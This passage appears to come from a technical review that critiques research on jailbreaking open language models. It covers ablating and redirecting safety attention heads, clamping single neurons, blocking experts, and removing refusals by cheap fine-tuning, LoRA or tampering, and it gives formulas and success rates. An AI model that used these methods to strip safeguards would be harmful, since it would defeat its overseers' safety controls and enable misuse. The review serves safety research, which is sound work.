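A large $\Delta$ doesn't prove that the chosen components are especially important to refusal, because damage anywhere in a model might disturb it. Researchers therefore repeat the test on the same number of random components, preferably from the same layers. If $\Delta$ is just as large for those, the chosen components matter no more than the others.

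The simplest way to switch off a component is to set its output to zero. But if its output is never near zero in normal use, later layers receive inputs unlike those in training, and the resulting behaviour may have nothing to do with safety. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that also accept images, instead replaces a neuron's output with an average value and compares each candidate neuron with 300 control neurons.

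Many studies pick candidate components that behave differently on harmful and harmless requests. Such a component predicts refusal but need not cause it. For example, a neuron that responds to the names of chemicals would be more active on requests about explosives than on requests for holiday tips, so it would predict refusals well on those prompts. But if later layers use it only to identify the topic, switching it off will not prevent any refusals.

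Ablation can also miss a component that does contribute. Suppose a model refuses whenever the contributions along the refusal direction total more than 5, and three heads contribute 4 each. Switching one head off leaves 8, so the model still refuses. Forcing that head to contribute −4 instead lowers the total to 4, the same as switching off two heads, and the model complies. Real models may also have backup features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the active safety features revealed dormant ones.

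### Safety heads in Llama 2

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that matter for refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They disabled a head either by shrinking its output to almost nothing or by flattening its attention, so that at position $i$ the head gives every position up to $i$ the same weight, $1/i$. A flattened head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over those positions instead of the information it would normally pick out.

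Zhou and colleagues' method for scoring attention heads took six GPU-hours on Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Generating full answers with each head disabled would have taken about 850. The method measures how much disabling a head changes the next-token probabilities for a single request, or the final layer's hidden states for a set of requests. Their Sahara algorithm uses the hidden-state score to build a group of heads, adding at each step the head that changes the hidden states most.

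When Zhou and colleagues picked the top head separately for each request and flattened its attention, the average attack success rate rose from 4% to 64% on Llama 2 and from 27% to 55% on Vicuna. A group of three heads, chosen once for all requests, reached about 72% on Llama 2. Larger groups did worse because the model began to write nonsense. Zhou and colleagues also flattened every head in Llama 2 individually, a more thorough test than a random control, and found that flattening most heads made almost no difference.

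The effect of disabling the heads depended heavily on the method. For the heads that Sahara chose on Llama 2, flattening the attention raised the ASR by 58 to 72 points, depending on the dataset and the number of heads, while shrinking the output changed it by between −1 and +3 points. Evidently, the model could still refuse without these heads' output, but refused much less often when they kept writing the wrong information. The contrast was weaker for heads chosen separately for each request, where shrinking the output added 3 to 45 points, and weaker still on Vicuna.

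The high figures also depend on the prompt format. Zhou and colleagues omitted the system prompt and Llama 2's usual template to isolate what the model had learned in training. With both included, the model complied with none of the requests before the change and with somewhat over 30% after it. They measured compliance with a keyword list, though they added filters for repetitive and very short answers.

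When *ASGuard* (2025) reran Sahara, the important heads it found were scattered across early and late layers. *Depth Charge* later targeted heads of this kind with its Safety Attention Head Attack.

### Drawing attention elsewhere

An attacker can also redirect a head's attention without touching the head. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so any new token that attracts attention takes it from the others. If $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials in the attention formula for the existing tokens, and $Z_{\text{adv}}$ the sum for the added ones, then every existing token's share shrinks by the factor

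$$\frac{Z}{Z+Z_{\text{adv}}}.$$

With $Z_{\text{adv}}$ three times as large as $Z$, a head that gave 76% of its attention to the system prompt now gives it 19%.

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) built a jailbreak that targets attention heads. They ranked heads by how much attention they pay to the system prompt while the model writes its answer. They then used gradients to find a few tokens that, when placed before the request, draw attention away from the system prompt in the layers where the highest-ranked heads are most prominent. The attacker needs the model's weights to find these tokens, but only prompt access to use them, because they are sent as ordinary text.

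They also zeroed the 20 top-ranked heads, without adding any tokens, to see whether refusal depended on them.

| Model | Refusals lost after zeroing 20 heads | Requests that succeeded after redirecting attention |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 39 | 72 of 200 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 of 49 | 60 of 200 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 50 | 2 of 200 |

Zeroing 20 random heads did not reduce refusals. Srivastava and Panda conclude that the rest of the model can compensate for a missing head but cannot detect when a working head attends to the wrong tokens. This fits quite well with Sahara, even though disabling a few heads broke refusal there. The effective method was flattening, which also leaves the head running on the wrong information. Shrinking the head's output in Sahara did as little as zeroing did in the later study.

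The table makes the comparison between zeroing and redirecting look cleaner than it is. Srivastava and Panda chose the heads because they attend to the system prompt, which doesn't show that refusal depended on them. The attack also targeted whole layers, so it may have worked through other heads. In a pilot with ten requests, they tried a version that ignored attention and only made a compliant answer more likely. On Mistral, it succeeded on four requests, as many as the layer-targeted attack. On Llama-3, it succeeded on none, while the layer-targeted attack succeeded on three. Ten requests are too few to tell whether targeting attention helps. The keyword judge could also have counted some gibberish as compliance.

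Gemma's resistance might come from its attention to the system prompt being spread across many layers. Its top 20 heads sit in 14 different layers, whereas Llama-3 has nine of its top 20 in the first layer. Srivastava and Panda offer this only as an observation, since the three models differ in many other ways.

### Heads that stay active during a jailbreak

Zhou and colleagues studied attention heads on ordinary harmful requests. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examines how successful attacks affect the heads. Yin and colleagues collected requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered in a jailbroken version, using attacks that included GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Of roughly 10,000 attack prompts, only 378 met both conditions for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. For each head up to the layer with the best refusal direction, Yin and colleagues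 measured how much its output contributed to that direction.

About 20 heads in each model, most of them in the first four layers, contributed much less under attack than on the plain request. Another 17 to 19 heads, mainly in layers 5 to 12, contributed more. Many other heads that distinguished harmful from harmless requests barely changed.

Yin and colleagues then tested the early heads on harmful requests without any jailbreak, pushing the heads' outputs against refusal rather than switching the heads off. Pushing eight heads raised the ASR from about 0% to 95.0% on Llama-3 and 81.6% on Llama-2. Pushing the full set gave 99.5% and 83.7%, while the same push on random heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%. The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the early heads have unusual influence over refusal. It does not prove that real jailbreaks work only through these heads, and Yin and colleagues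 don't claim that it does.

The evidence that the later heads still detect harm is more mixed. Pushing them against refusal in the same way during an attack lowered average activity in the middle layers by only 18% on Llama-2 and 14% on Llama-3, so other components probably sustain much of the signal. The later heads' extra activity also came from the words of the jailbreak template rather than the harmful request inside it, so these heads may partly be responding to text that looks like a jailbreak.

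A separate test supports the broader claim that the information survives. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads a wider set of activations and needs no training. On a dataset of adversarial prompts, it scored 0.907 out of 1 for Qwen-7B, while the model's own refusals scored 0.483. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong.

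### Safety neurons

The best-controlled neuron study restored safety instead of removing it. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activity had changed. They then ran the version without safety training, replacing the top neurons' values at every token with those from the safety-trained version. Replacing the values of about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety improvement, as scored by a separate model. Doing the same with equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

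This result follows partly from the design, since the safety training could only rescale the activity of feed-forward neurons and anything the models learned had to be visible there. The design did not guarantee that so few neurons would be enough, though 20,000 is still a large number. The experiment shows that these neurons can restore safe behaviour, but it does not show that a model loses that behaviour without them.

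In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) searched seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, for neurons that are far more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones and that affect the probability of a refusal. Changing one such neuron in each model gave an average attack success rate of 91.7% on JailbreakBench. Projecting out the refusal direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, gave 93.1% on the same models and requests.

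Kazemi and colleagues describe this as suppressing the neuron, but they held its value far past zero, on the opposite side from where harmful requests put it. If $a$ is the neuron's normal activity and $w$ is its fixed vector, holding the activity at $m$ changes the hidden state by

$$(m-a)\,w.$$

When $m$ is large, this is much the same as steering with the vector $w$ at one layer. The result shows that an attacker can prevent refusals by changing one neuron, but not that refusal normally depends on that neuron. In Qwen3-14B, changing any one of at least three neurons was enough, which suggests that refusal doesn't normally depend on a single one.

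Pushing random neurons equally hard would test how special such a neuron is. Kazemi and colleagues tried the same attack on single coordinates of the hidden state, which serves as a partial control. The best candidates succeeded only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 39% on Qwen3-8B. Pushing the neuron also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 8.8 points. A gentler push, scaled to how strongly each prompt activates the neuron, cut the loss to 0.6 points and still succeeded 90.4% of the time.

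Attacks that switch neurons off seem to need many more of them than attacks that push strongly on one. According to Kazemi and colleagues, NeuroStrike prunes hundreds to thousands of neurons per model and has an average attack success rate of 76.9% across more than 20 models. The models and judges differ between studies, but the direction of the gap is what one would expect if many neurons contribute to refusal and a strong push on one can outweigh the rest.

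### Experts and routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer decides which experts process each token. The router multiplies the hidden state $x$ by a trained matrix to get one score per expert and turns the scores into probabilities $p_e$. Only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer adds their weighted outputs:

$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_e\,F_e(x).$$

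GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer and uses four for each token. An attacker who runs the model can block an expert, and the router then sends that expert's tokens to other experts.

*SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that a model uses often on plain harmful requests but not on jailbroken versions of them. It drew repeated samples of prompts and kept only the experts that ranked highly in every sample, so that the choice didn't depend on any single set of prompts. Disabling just 12 of these experts, 0.2% of the 6,144 in a Qwen3 model, lowered the refusal rate by 22%, though most refusals remained.

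Selecting experts by how often the router uses them can pick out experts that predict refusal without causing it. Routers respond strongly to subject matter, and harmful requests tend to be about different topics from harmless ones, so the router may use an expert often on harmful prompts because of their topic. *RARE* (2026) compared refusals and compliant answers to the same request and found that routing changed much less between them than between different requests.

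Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested this selection method against random choice in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They computed steering vectors from the outputs of single experts, and compared vectors from experts with large routing differences to vectors from experts picked at random from the rest. The "safety experts" gave better vectors only in GPT-OSS-20B, where their average success rate without a system prompt was 32%, against 12% for random experts. In OLMoE they did no better than random, and in Mixtral with a short safety prompt they did much worse, at 4% against 21%. Because this experiment used experts for steering instead of disabling them, it doesn't refute *SAFEx*, but it shows that routing is a poor guide to which experts can influence refusal.

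The same paper compares steering a single expert with steering the whole hidden state. Steering the whole hidden state succeeded on 66% to 94% of requests across the three models and three system-prompt settings. Steering the best single expert recovered 78% of that success rate on average. This figure overstates the effect of steering, because Marbut and colleagues did not subtract the requests that the models answered anyway. OLMoE without a system prompt complied with 64% of requests before any steering and 90% when the whole hidden state was steered, so doing nothing would "recover" 71%. GPT-OSS rarely complied without steering, and the best single expert recovered between 34% and 112%, depending on the system prompt. If "deeper" means a finer target, the expert results don't support the depth claim, and the single neuron at best matched the refusal direction.

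### Where in the stack refusal forms

Later work broadly agrees with Arditi and colleagues that the best refusal directions come from layers near the middle of the model. Yin and colleagues found them at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. In Kazemi and colleagues' seven models, the position ranged from about 30% of the way through the layers in Llama-3.1-70B to about 70% in Qwen3-32B.

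The heads that feed this direction can be in much earlier layers, like the heads that jailbreaks suppress. This is compatible with what Xu, Huang and colleagues found, that shifting the hidden state at the very start of the model has no effect. Early heads select which information to carry forward, and the model has to combine that information before the hidden state clearly shows that a request is harmful. An attack can therefore work at an early or middle layer, depending on what it changes, and these results give no evidence that the last layers are a better target.

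*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, varied how many layers run. Some systems save computation by letting a model answer from an intermediate layer. The study added exits to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B after layers 15, 18 and 21. Each exit has its own one extra layer, trained to imitate the full model's output while the original weights stay fixed. The researchers ran GCG separately against each exit and the full model, on 50 requests from each of two datasets.

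| Model | Requests | ASR at the exit after layer 15 | ASR with all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 36% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | AdvBench | 46% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B | HarmBench | 4% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | AdvBench | 2% | 28% |

Stopping before the final layer made Llama-3 much harder to jailbreak but had little effect on Llama-2, where the difference was four requests out of 50 on each dataset. GCG's loss was also lowest on the full model in every case, so the suffixes were easier to optimise when all the layers ran.

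Lower ability may explain some of Llama-3's resistance. At the first exit, it scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 25% for guessing and 62% for the full model. At the exit after layer 18, it scored 61% on MMLU, but the ASR was still only 12% on HarmBench and 0% on AdvBench. Lower ability could still be part of the reason at that exit, because other test scores were well below the full model's.

These figures are weak evidence about whether acting deeper in the model helps an attacker, because every attack was entered as text and only the number of layers that processed it varied. The study also tested only early exits, so its results don't show what happens when a model skips some middle layers but keeps the late ones. Such a model might lose part of the computation behind refusal while keeping more of its ability to answer.

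## The study that says deeper attacks succeed more often

The attacks on heads, neurons and experts gave little support to the claim that deeper attacks succeed more often, but *Depth Charge* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, March 2026) presents it as a clear rule. The researchers argue that existing attacks work at shallow levels of the model, so defences that stop them give a false sense of security. They say safety training reaches only those levels and leaves deeper attention heads poorly aligned. Their main evidence is a new attack on attention heads, the Safety Attention Head Attack (SAHA), which had higher success rates than seven earlier methods on three open models.

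### How SAHA chooses heads and shifts them

SAHA first switches off attention heads and ranks them by how much the model's safety performance falls. It then selects the top-ranked heads from every layer, which spreads the changes throughout the model.

SAHA decides how far to shift the chosen heads by extending SCAV's method, which uses a linear classifier to find the smallest shift that makes a request look harmless. Wu and colleagues train their classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. Let $e$ be the outputs of the heads, joined into one vector. The classifier gives $e$ the score $w\cdot e+b$, and a higher score means a higher probability that the request is safe. The attacker picks a target probability $P_0$ and may change only the coordinates of the chosen heads $\mathcal S$.

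Adding $\varepsilon v$ to the outputs raises the score by $\varepsilon\,(w\cdot v)$. Among unit vectors confined to the chosen heads, $w\cdot v$ is largest when $v$ points along $w_{\mathcal S}$, the part of $w$ that belongs to those heads. The smallest sufficient shift is therefore

$$v=\frac{w_{\mathcal S}}{\lVert w_{\mathcal S}\rVert},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\mathrm{logit}(P_0)-b-w\cdot e}{\lVert w_{\mathcal S}\rVert}.$$

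This is SCAV's formula with $w_{\mathcal S}$ in place of $w$, except that the classifier now estimates safety instead of harm. Suppose there are four heads with one output each, $w=(1,2,2,4)$, and the score has to rise by 10. The shift has length $10/5=2$ if all four heads may change, 2.5 if only the fourth may change, and 10 if only the first may change. Changing fewer heads requires a larger shift, as Wu and colleagues also found when they measured the shifts in real models.

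The formula finds a shift that satisfies the classifier, which doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Shifting head outputs also doesn't give the attacker a new way to influence the model. These outputs reach later layers only through the layer's output matrix $W^O$, which maps them into the residual stream, so shifting the heads in a layer by $\varepsilon v$ adds $\varepsilon W^O v$ to the stream. An attacker who steers hidden states could add the same vector at the same point and get the same answers. Working with heads may help an attacker find a better vector, but that vector could still be added directly to the hidden state.

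### The comparison with seven other attacks

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B on two sets of 100 requests, JailbreakBench (JBB) and MaliciousInstruct (MI). Four of the baselines are text attacks, and the other three change hidden states: SCAV, contrastive activation addition (CAA), and ConVA, which steers a model towards chosen values. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the answers, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share it labelled unsafe. The last column of the table averages each row.

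| Attack | Level | Llama 3.1, JBB | Llama 3.1, MI | Qwen1.5, JBB | Qwen1.5, MI | DeepSeek, JBB | DeepSeek, MI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6% | 1% | 6% | 3% | 29% | 10% | 9% |
| PAIR | Text | 57% | 60% | 10% | 3% | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| GCG | Text | 10% | 3% | 47% | 60% | 37% | 37% | 32% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 40% | 67% | 57% | 83% | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Text | 13% | 17% | 63% | 63% | 13% | 20% | 32% |
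| SCAV | Hidden states | 55% | 68% | 71% | 80% | 85% | 74% | 72% |
| CAA | Hidden states | 14% | 22% | 39% | 70% | 37% | 34% | 36% |
| ConVA | Hidden states | 19% | 9% | 59% | 85% | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| SAHA | Components | 85% | 87% | 82% | 86% | 91% | 81% | 85% |

SAHA has the highest success rate in all six columns, although on Qwen1.5 with MaliciousInstruct it leads ConVA by only one request. The text attacks average 39% and the hidden-state attacks 46%, so the three levels rank in the order the depth claim predicts.

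The increase in success from text attacks to hidden-state attacks is much less consistent than those two averages suggest. Hidden-state attacks did worse on average than text attacks in three of the six columns, both Llama 3.1 columns and one DeepSeek column. Their overall lead comes almost entirely from Qwen1.5. On the other two models, both kinds of attack average 35%.

Success depended much more on the attack method than on the level it attacked. Average success rates ranged from 29% to 72% for hidden-state methods and from 32% to 62% for text methods, while the two levels differed by only seven points overall. On Llama 3.1 with JailbreakBench, PAIR, a text attack that uses only the model's answers, succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 55% for SCAV, a hidden-state attack.

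Even a two-point gap like that one is probably too small to measure with these data. All 24 success rates for the text attacks are multiples of one thirtieth, rounded to whole percentages. For example, 57% is 17 out of 30, and 83% is 25 out of 30. Fewer than a third of whole percentages match a multiple of one thirtieth in this way, and only six of the 24 rates for the other attacks do. Wu and colleagues therefore seem to have run the text attacks on 30 requests from each set and the rest on all 100. With 30 requests, an attack that really works half the time could easily score anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

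### How strong the baselines were

Several baselines barely worked. GCG raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 by four percentage points on one set and two on the other. PAIR did no better than no attack on Qwen1.5 with MaliciousInstruct. ConVA reduced DeepSeek's harmful answers from 29% to 3% on one set and from 10% to none on the other. ConVA and CAA are general steering methods, so SCAV is the only hidden-state baseline built to jailbreak models.

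Other researchers have got much higher success rates than Wu and colleagues did from the same text attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. In tests by Li and colleagues, GCG scored between 64% and 69% on their measure of harmfulness, compared with 10% and 3% in Wu and colleagues' study. In tests by He and colleagues, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 92% of HarmBench requests, compared with 13% and 17% in Wu and colleagues' study. They also ran text attacks on JailbreakBench, the same requests that Wu and colleagues used. Six attacks that use an attacker model reached 60% within 100 calls to the model, and three of those reached 90%, more than SAHA's 85%.

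These figures are not directly comparable with SAHA's, because He and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of up to 100 answers was harmful, and they used a newer version of Llama Guard. But they show that the text attacks in the table are much weaker than the best text attacks on this model.

SCAV's results raise a similar doubt, which matters more because SCAV is SAHA's closest rival. Xu, Huang and colleagues, who created SCAV, had GPT-4 judge whether its answers were relevant to the request and whether they were useful. On Qwen1.5-7B, 78% to 86% were relevant and 66% to 78% useful, depending on the dataset. Wu and colleagues' 71% and 80% for that model are consistent with these figures. On Llama-3-8B, Xu, Huang and colleagues reported 90% to 94% relevant and 82% to 92% useful, but SCAV scores only 55% and 68% in the table on Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the same model.

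The newer model may resist SCAV better, and the requests and judges were different. Still, Llama 3.1 accounts for about three-fifths of SAHA's 13-point average lead over SCAV. If SCAV had scored 82% on Llama 3.1, the lowest of those four figures, SAHA's average lead would be about six points.

The table also leaves out the best-known hidden-state attack, removing the refusal direction. That attack had an average success rate of 93.1% on JailbreakBench in Kazemi and colleagues' tests, while SAHA averaged 86% on the same benchmark. The target models differ, so this doesn't prove that the older attack is better, but a study presented as evidence that one level is more vulnerable should have included it.

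Researchers who compare their new method with earlier ones know their own best and have the most reason to tune it. To keep the comparison fair, they can give every attack the same budget, as He and colleagues did, or run each one with the settings from its original paper. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) does the second, but also reports how many tokens each attack uses. *Depth Charge* doesn't show that the attacks received comparable effort by either standard.

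### One judge and a similarity score

Every success rate in the table depends on the classifier Llama Guard 3. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared it and three other automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 answers, most of them to attacked requests. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The test was hard because it included only answers that another automatic judge had already classified as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise.

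If Llama Guard 3 mislabelled the same fraction of answers for every attack, all the scores would be too high but SAHA would still come first. Errors that favour one kind of attack could change the ranking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found such a change in one comparison, where Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They did not test attacks on hidden states or heads, so nobody knows whether the judge's errors favour SAHA or PAIR.

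A second judge of a different kind would have been an easy check on the first. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested a dedicated safety classifier and three general chat models on 596 answers that people had labelled. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless. The chat models raised fewer false alarms in some cases but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers.

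Wu and colleagues also score how similar in meaning each answer is to the request. They use this score to argue that SAHA's answers stay on topic, while other hidden-state attacks give up relevance in order to succeed. But a refusal can also be on topic, since a sentence declining to explain how to commit tax fraud is still about tax fraud. Without any attack, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to only 1% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, yet its answers scored 0.84 for similarity, the same as SAHA's.

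SCAV, SAHA's main rival, averages 0.77 on this measure, the same as SAHA, so the supposed trade-off doesn't apply to it. The score measures topic rather than usefulness, so it could easily miss flaws such as repetition or inconsistency. Xu, Huang and colleagues found such flaws in 20% to 26% of SCAV's answers on Qwen1.5. Wu and colleagues would have needed human readers, or a judge of usefulness, to know whether SAHA's answers have the same flaws.

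The models are also old for a paper from March 2026. DeepSeek-LLM-7B came out in late 2023 and the other two in 2024. All three have 7 or 8 billion parameters and answer without a separate reasoning phase. DeepSeek-LLM-7B gave unsafe answers to 29% of the JailbreakBench requests even without an attack. These results don't show whether SAHA works as well on newer and larger models.

### What the results say about depth

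SAHA and SCAV are 13 points apart but need the same access, since both require the attacker to run the model and change its internal values. If "deeper" means greater access, only the comparison with text attacks is relevant, and the hidden-state baselines did no better than the text attacks on two of the three models.

SAHA has a finer target than SCAV, but it works best when it isn't very selective. Its success rose steadily with the share of heads it was allowed to change. On Qwen1.5 and DeepSeek, it came close to its peak only when that share was between 50% and 70%. On Llama 3.1, its success rose little until the share passed about 45%, then rose quickly. Half of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads is 512. The paper's conclusion describes this as "a minimal subset of attention heads", which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

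The method for choosing heads also made little difference. Instead of switching heads off to rank them, Wu and colleagues tried training a classifier on each head's output and picking the heads with the most accurate classifiers. The outputs of these heads help predict whether a request is harmful, but the heads need not influence refusal. This version still averaged 82%, three points below the full attack and ten above SCAV. Most of SAHA's lead over SCAV must therefore come from something other than its ranking of heads. None of the four versions compared used heads picked at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of heads matters.

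The paper's evidence is mixed on which layers contain the critical heads. The heads that the ranking selected most often cluster around layer 7 in Llama 3.1 and layer 5 in Qwen1.5, both in the first quarter of the model. Only DeepSeek fits the paper's account, with most of its critical heads in the middle and upper layers.

Wu and colleagues also report that head 31, the last-numbered head in each layer, was prominent in all three models. They suggest that it gathers safety information just before the model produces its output, but the heads in a layer run in parallel, so a head's number doesn't show when it runs. There is no obvious reason for an important head to have the same number in three separately trained models, so the pattern may come from the ranking method.

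SAHA can also choose heads from one ranking of the whole model instead of taking some from each layer. This global version averaged 78%, compared with 85% for the version that takes heads from each layer. One passage in the paper says the global version concentrates its changes in the early layers, while another says it concentrates them in the deeper layers when few heads are allowed. If the changes were concentrated in deeper layers, that made the attack worse. If they were concentrated in early layers, the result fits the depth claim better, but the paper would still need to compare early and late layers directly, with the same number of heads and the same size of shift.

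The explanation based on shallow safety training also conflicts with how SAHA selects heads. It picks the heads whose removal damages safety most, which are presumably heads that safety training has used. Poorly aligned heads should contribute little to refusal, so removing them should do little damage and SAHA should rank them low. A test of the explanation would have to compare the same heads before and after safety training to see whether the deeper ones changed less.

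### What the authors could reply

Comparing only the best method at each level gives 62% for AutoDAN, 72% for SCAV and 85% for SAHA, which is the order Wu and colleagues predicted. They could reasonably argue that averaging over each level is unfair to hidden-state attacks, because two of the three were never designed as jailbreaks. But when one method represents each level, the order depends on which methods the researchers included. Adding a stronger text attack or the refusal direction could change it.

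There may also be a good reason to change so many heads. Spreading a shift over half the heads allows each one to change less, which may damage the answer less than changing a few heads a lot. That would explain why SAHA needs so many, though it also means the attack is more like ordinary steering than a targeted change to a few critical parts.

Wu and colleagues' best argument is probably SAHA's consistency. Its success rate stayed between 81% and 91% in all six columns, while SCAV's ranged from 55% to 85% and AutoDAN's from 40% to 83%. Sampling error can't explain SAHA's overall lead of 79 requests out of 600 over SCAV. Unless the judge or the weak Llama 3.1 baseline accounts for the whole lead, they have found a better way of computing shifts inside a model.

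*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Jha and colleagues, 2026), another study of attention heads, offers them some support. Its attack switches off ten heads chosen separately for each request and adds a random vector perpendicular to any output those heads could have produced. Over three models and four datasets, it beat ArrAttack, the strongest text attack in the comparison, by an average of 5.9 points with GPT-4o as judge and 5.0 with GPT-5. The lead is much smaller than SAHA's, mainly because the text attack was much stronger. With GPT-4o as judge, ArrAttack succeeded on 80% to 94% of requests, depending on the model and dataset.

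Pramanik and colleagues also ran the control that *Depth Charge* lacks. When they picked the heads at random on Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, success fell from 96.8% to 81.4%. Choosing the heads helped, but the attack kept most of its success without it. In a separate test, they gave the text attacks no more computation than their own attack used. Their totals look too low, at about half a trillion operations per success on a 70-billion-parameter model, which needs about 0.14 trillion for a single token. If the relative figures are right, though, the attack on heads used about as much computation as ArrAttack and succeeded slightly more often.

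## Text, embedding, hidden-state and weight attacks tested on the same models

*Depth Charge* compares attacks down to the level of attention heads but does not include attacks on the weights. Other researchers have tested weight attacks alongside shallower ones. Their results provide some of the best support for the depth claim, but most of that support comes from a task that has little to do with refusal.

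### Changing the weights by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a new set of examples. To jailbreak a model this way, an attacker collects $m$ requests $u_i$, pairs each with a compliant answer $a_i$ and a system prompt $s_i$, and looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights that makes those answers more likely:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(a_i\mid s_i,u_i).$$

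GCG, soft prompts and fine-tuning all reduce a similar loss, but the first two are usually optimized only for a compliant opening, while fine-tuning fits complete answers. The attacker can also reuse the fine-tuned model on later requests without searching again.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on small sets of harmful examples and tested them on 330 requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top score on a five-point scale. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 100 examples, the Llama 2 figure rose to 80.0%. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company has since restricted.

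The training examples don't have to be harmful. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten conversations in which the model takes on an obedient persona and carries out innocent instructions. After training on these for the most effective length, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 87.3% of requests and Llama 2 to 72.1%, up from 0% for both. The test requests addressed the model by its new persona, so this attack combined a change to the weights with a text framing, which didn't work alone on the original models.

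Developers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it for an ordinary purpose, such as customer service. One pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues suggest the model may forget part of its safety training, or training it to be helpful may work against refusing.

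Fine-tuning every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the cost by freezing each weight matrix $W$ and training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product adjusts it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$. The factor $\alpha$ scales the adjustment. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $r=16$, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

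According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the reasons safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

Removing the refusal direction from the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did, is also a low-rank change. It subtracts $\hat r(\hat r^{\top}W)$, a column multiplied by a row, from $W$, so LoRA with $r=1$ could in principle learn the same edit in any matrix it adjusts. But Arditi and colleagues calculated their change from averages of hidden states, whereas LoRA has to find one by training.

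### Recovering forgotten biology

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran five text attacks and six "tampering" attacks, their term for attacks that change something inside the model. The text attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, a modified PAIR, a handwritten prompt, and BEAST, a token search that doesn't use gradients. One tampering attack changed the input embeddings, another changed the hidden states at layer 5, and a third pruned 15% of the weights. The other three fine-tuned the model, one of them on harmless text only.

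Most of the target models had been trained to remove specific knowledge rather than to refuse requests. Che and colleagues used eight "unlearning" methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model while training with each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives a score of about 25%.

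The table shows accuracy for the original model and for each method's best version, judged on both forgetting and general ability. It highlights ELM, which trains the model to imitate someone without the knowledge, and TAR, which trains it to withstand fine-tuning.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
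| Average of the eight methods | 28% | 32% | 61% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best text attack recovered an average of 4 points of accuracy, compared with 33 for the best tampering attack. TAR resisted the attacks best, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. The model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of written answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

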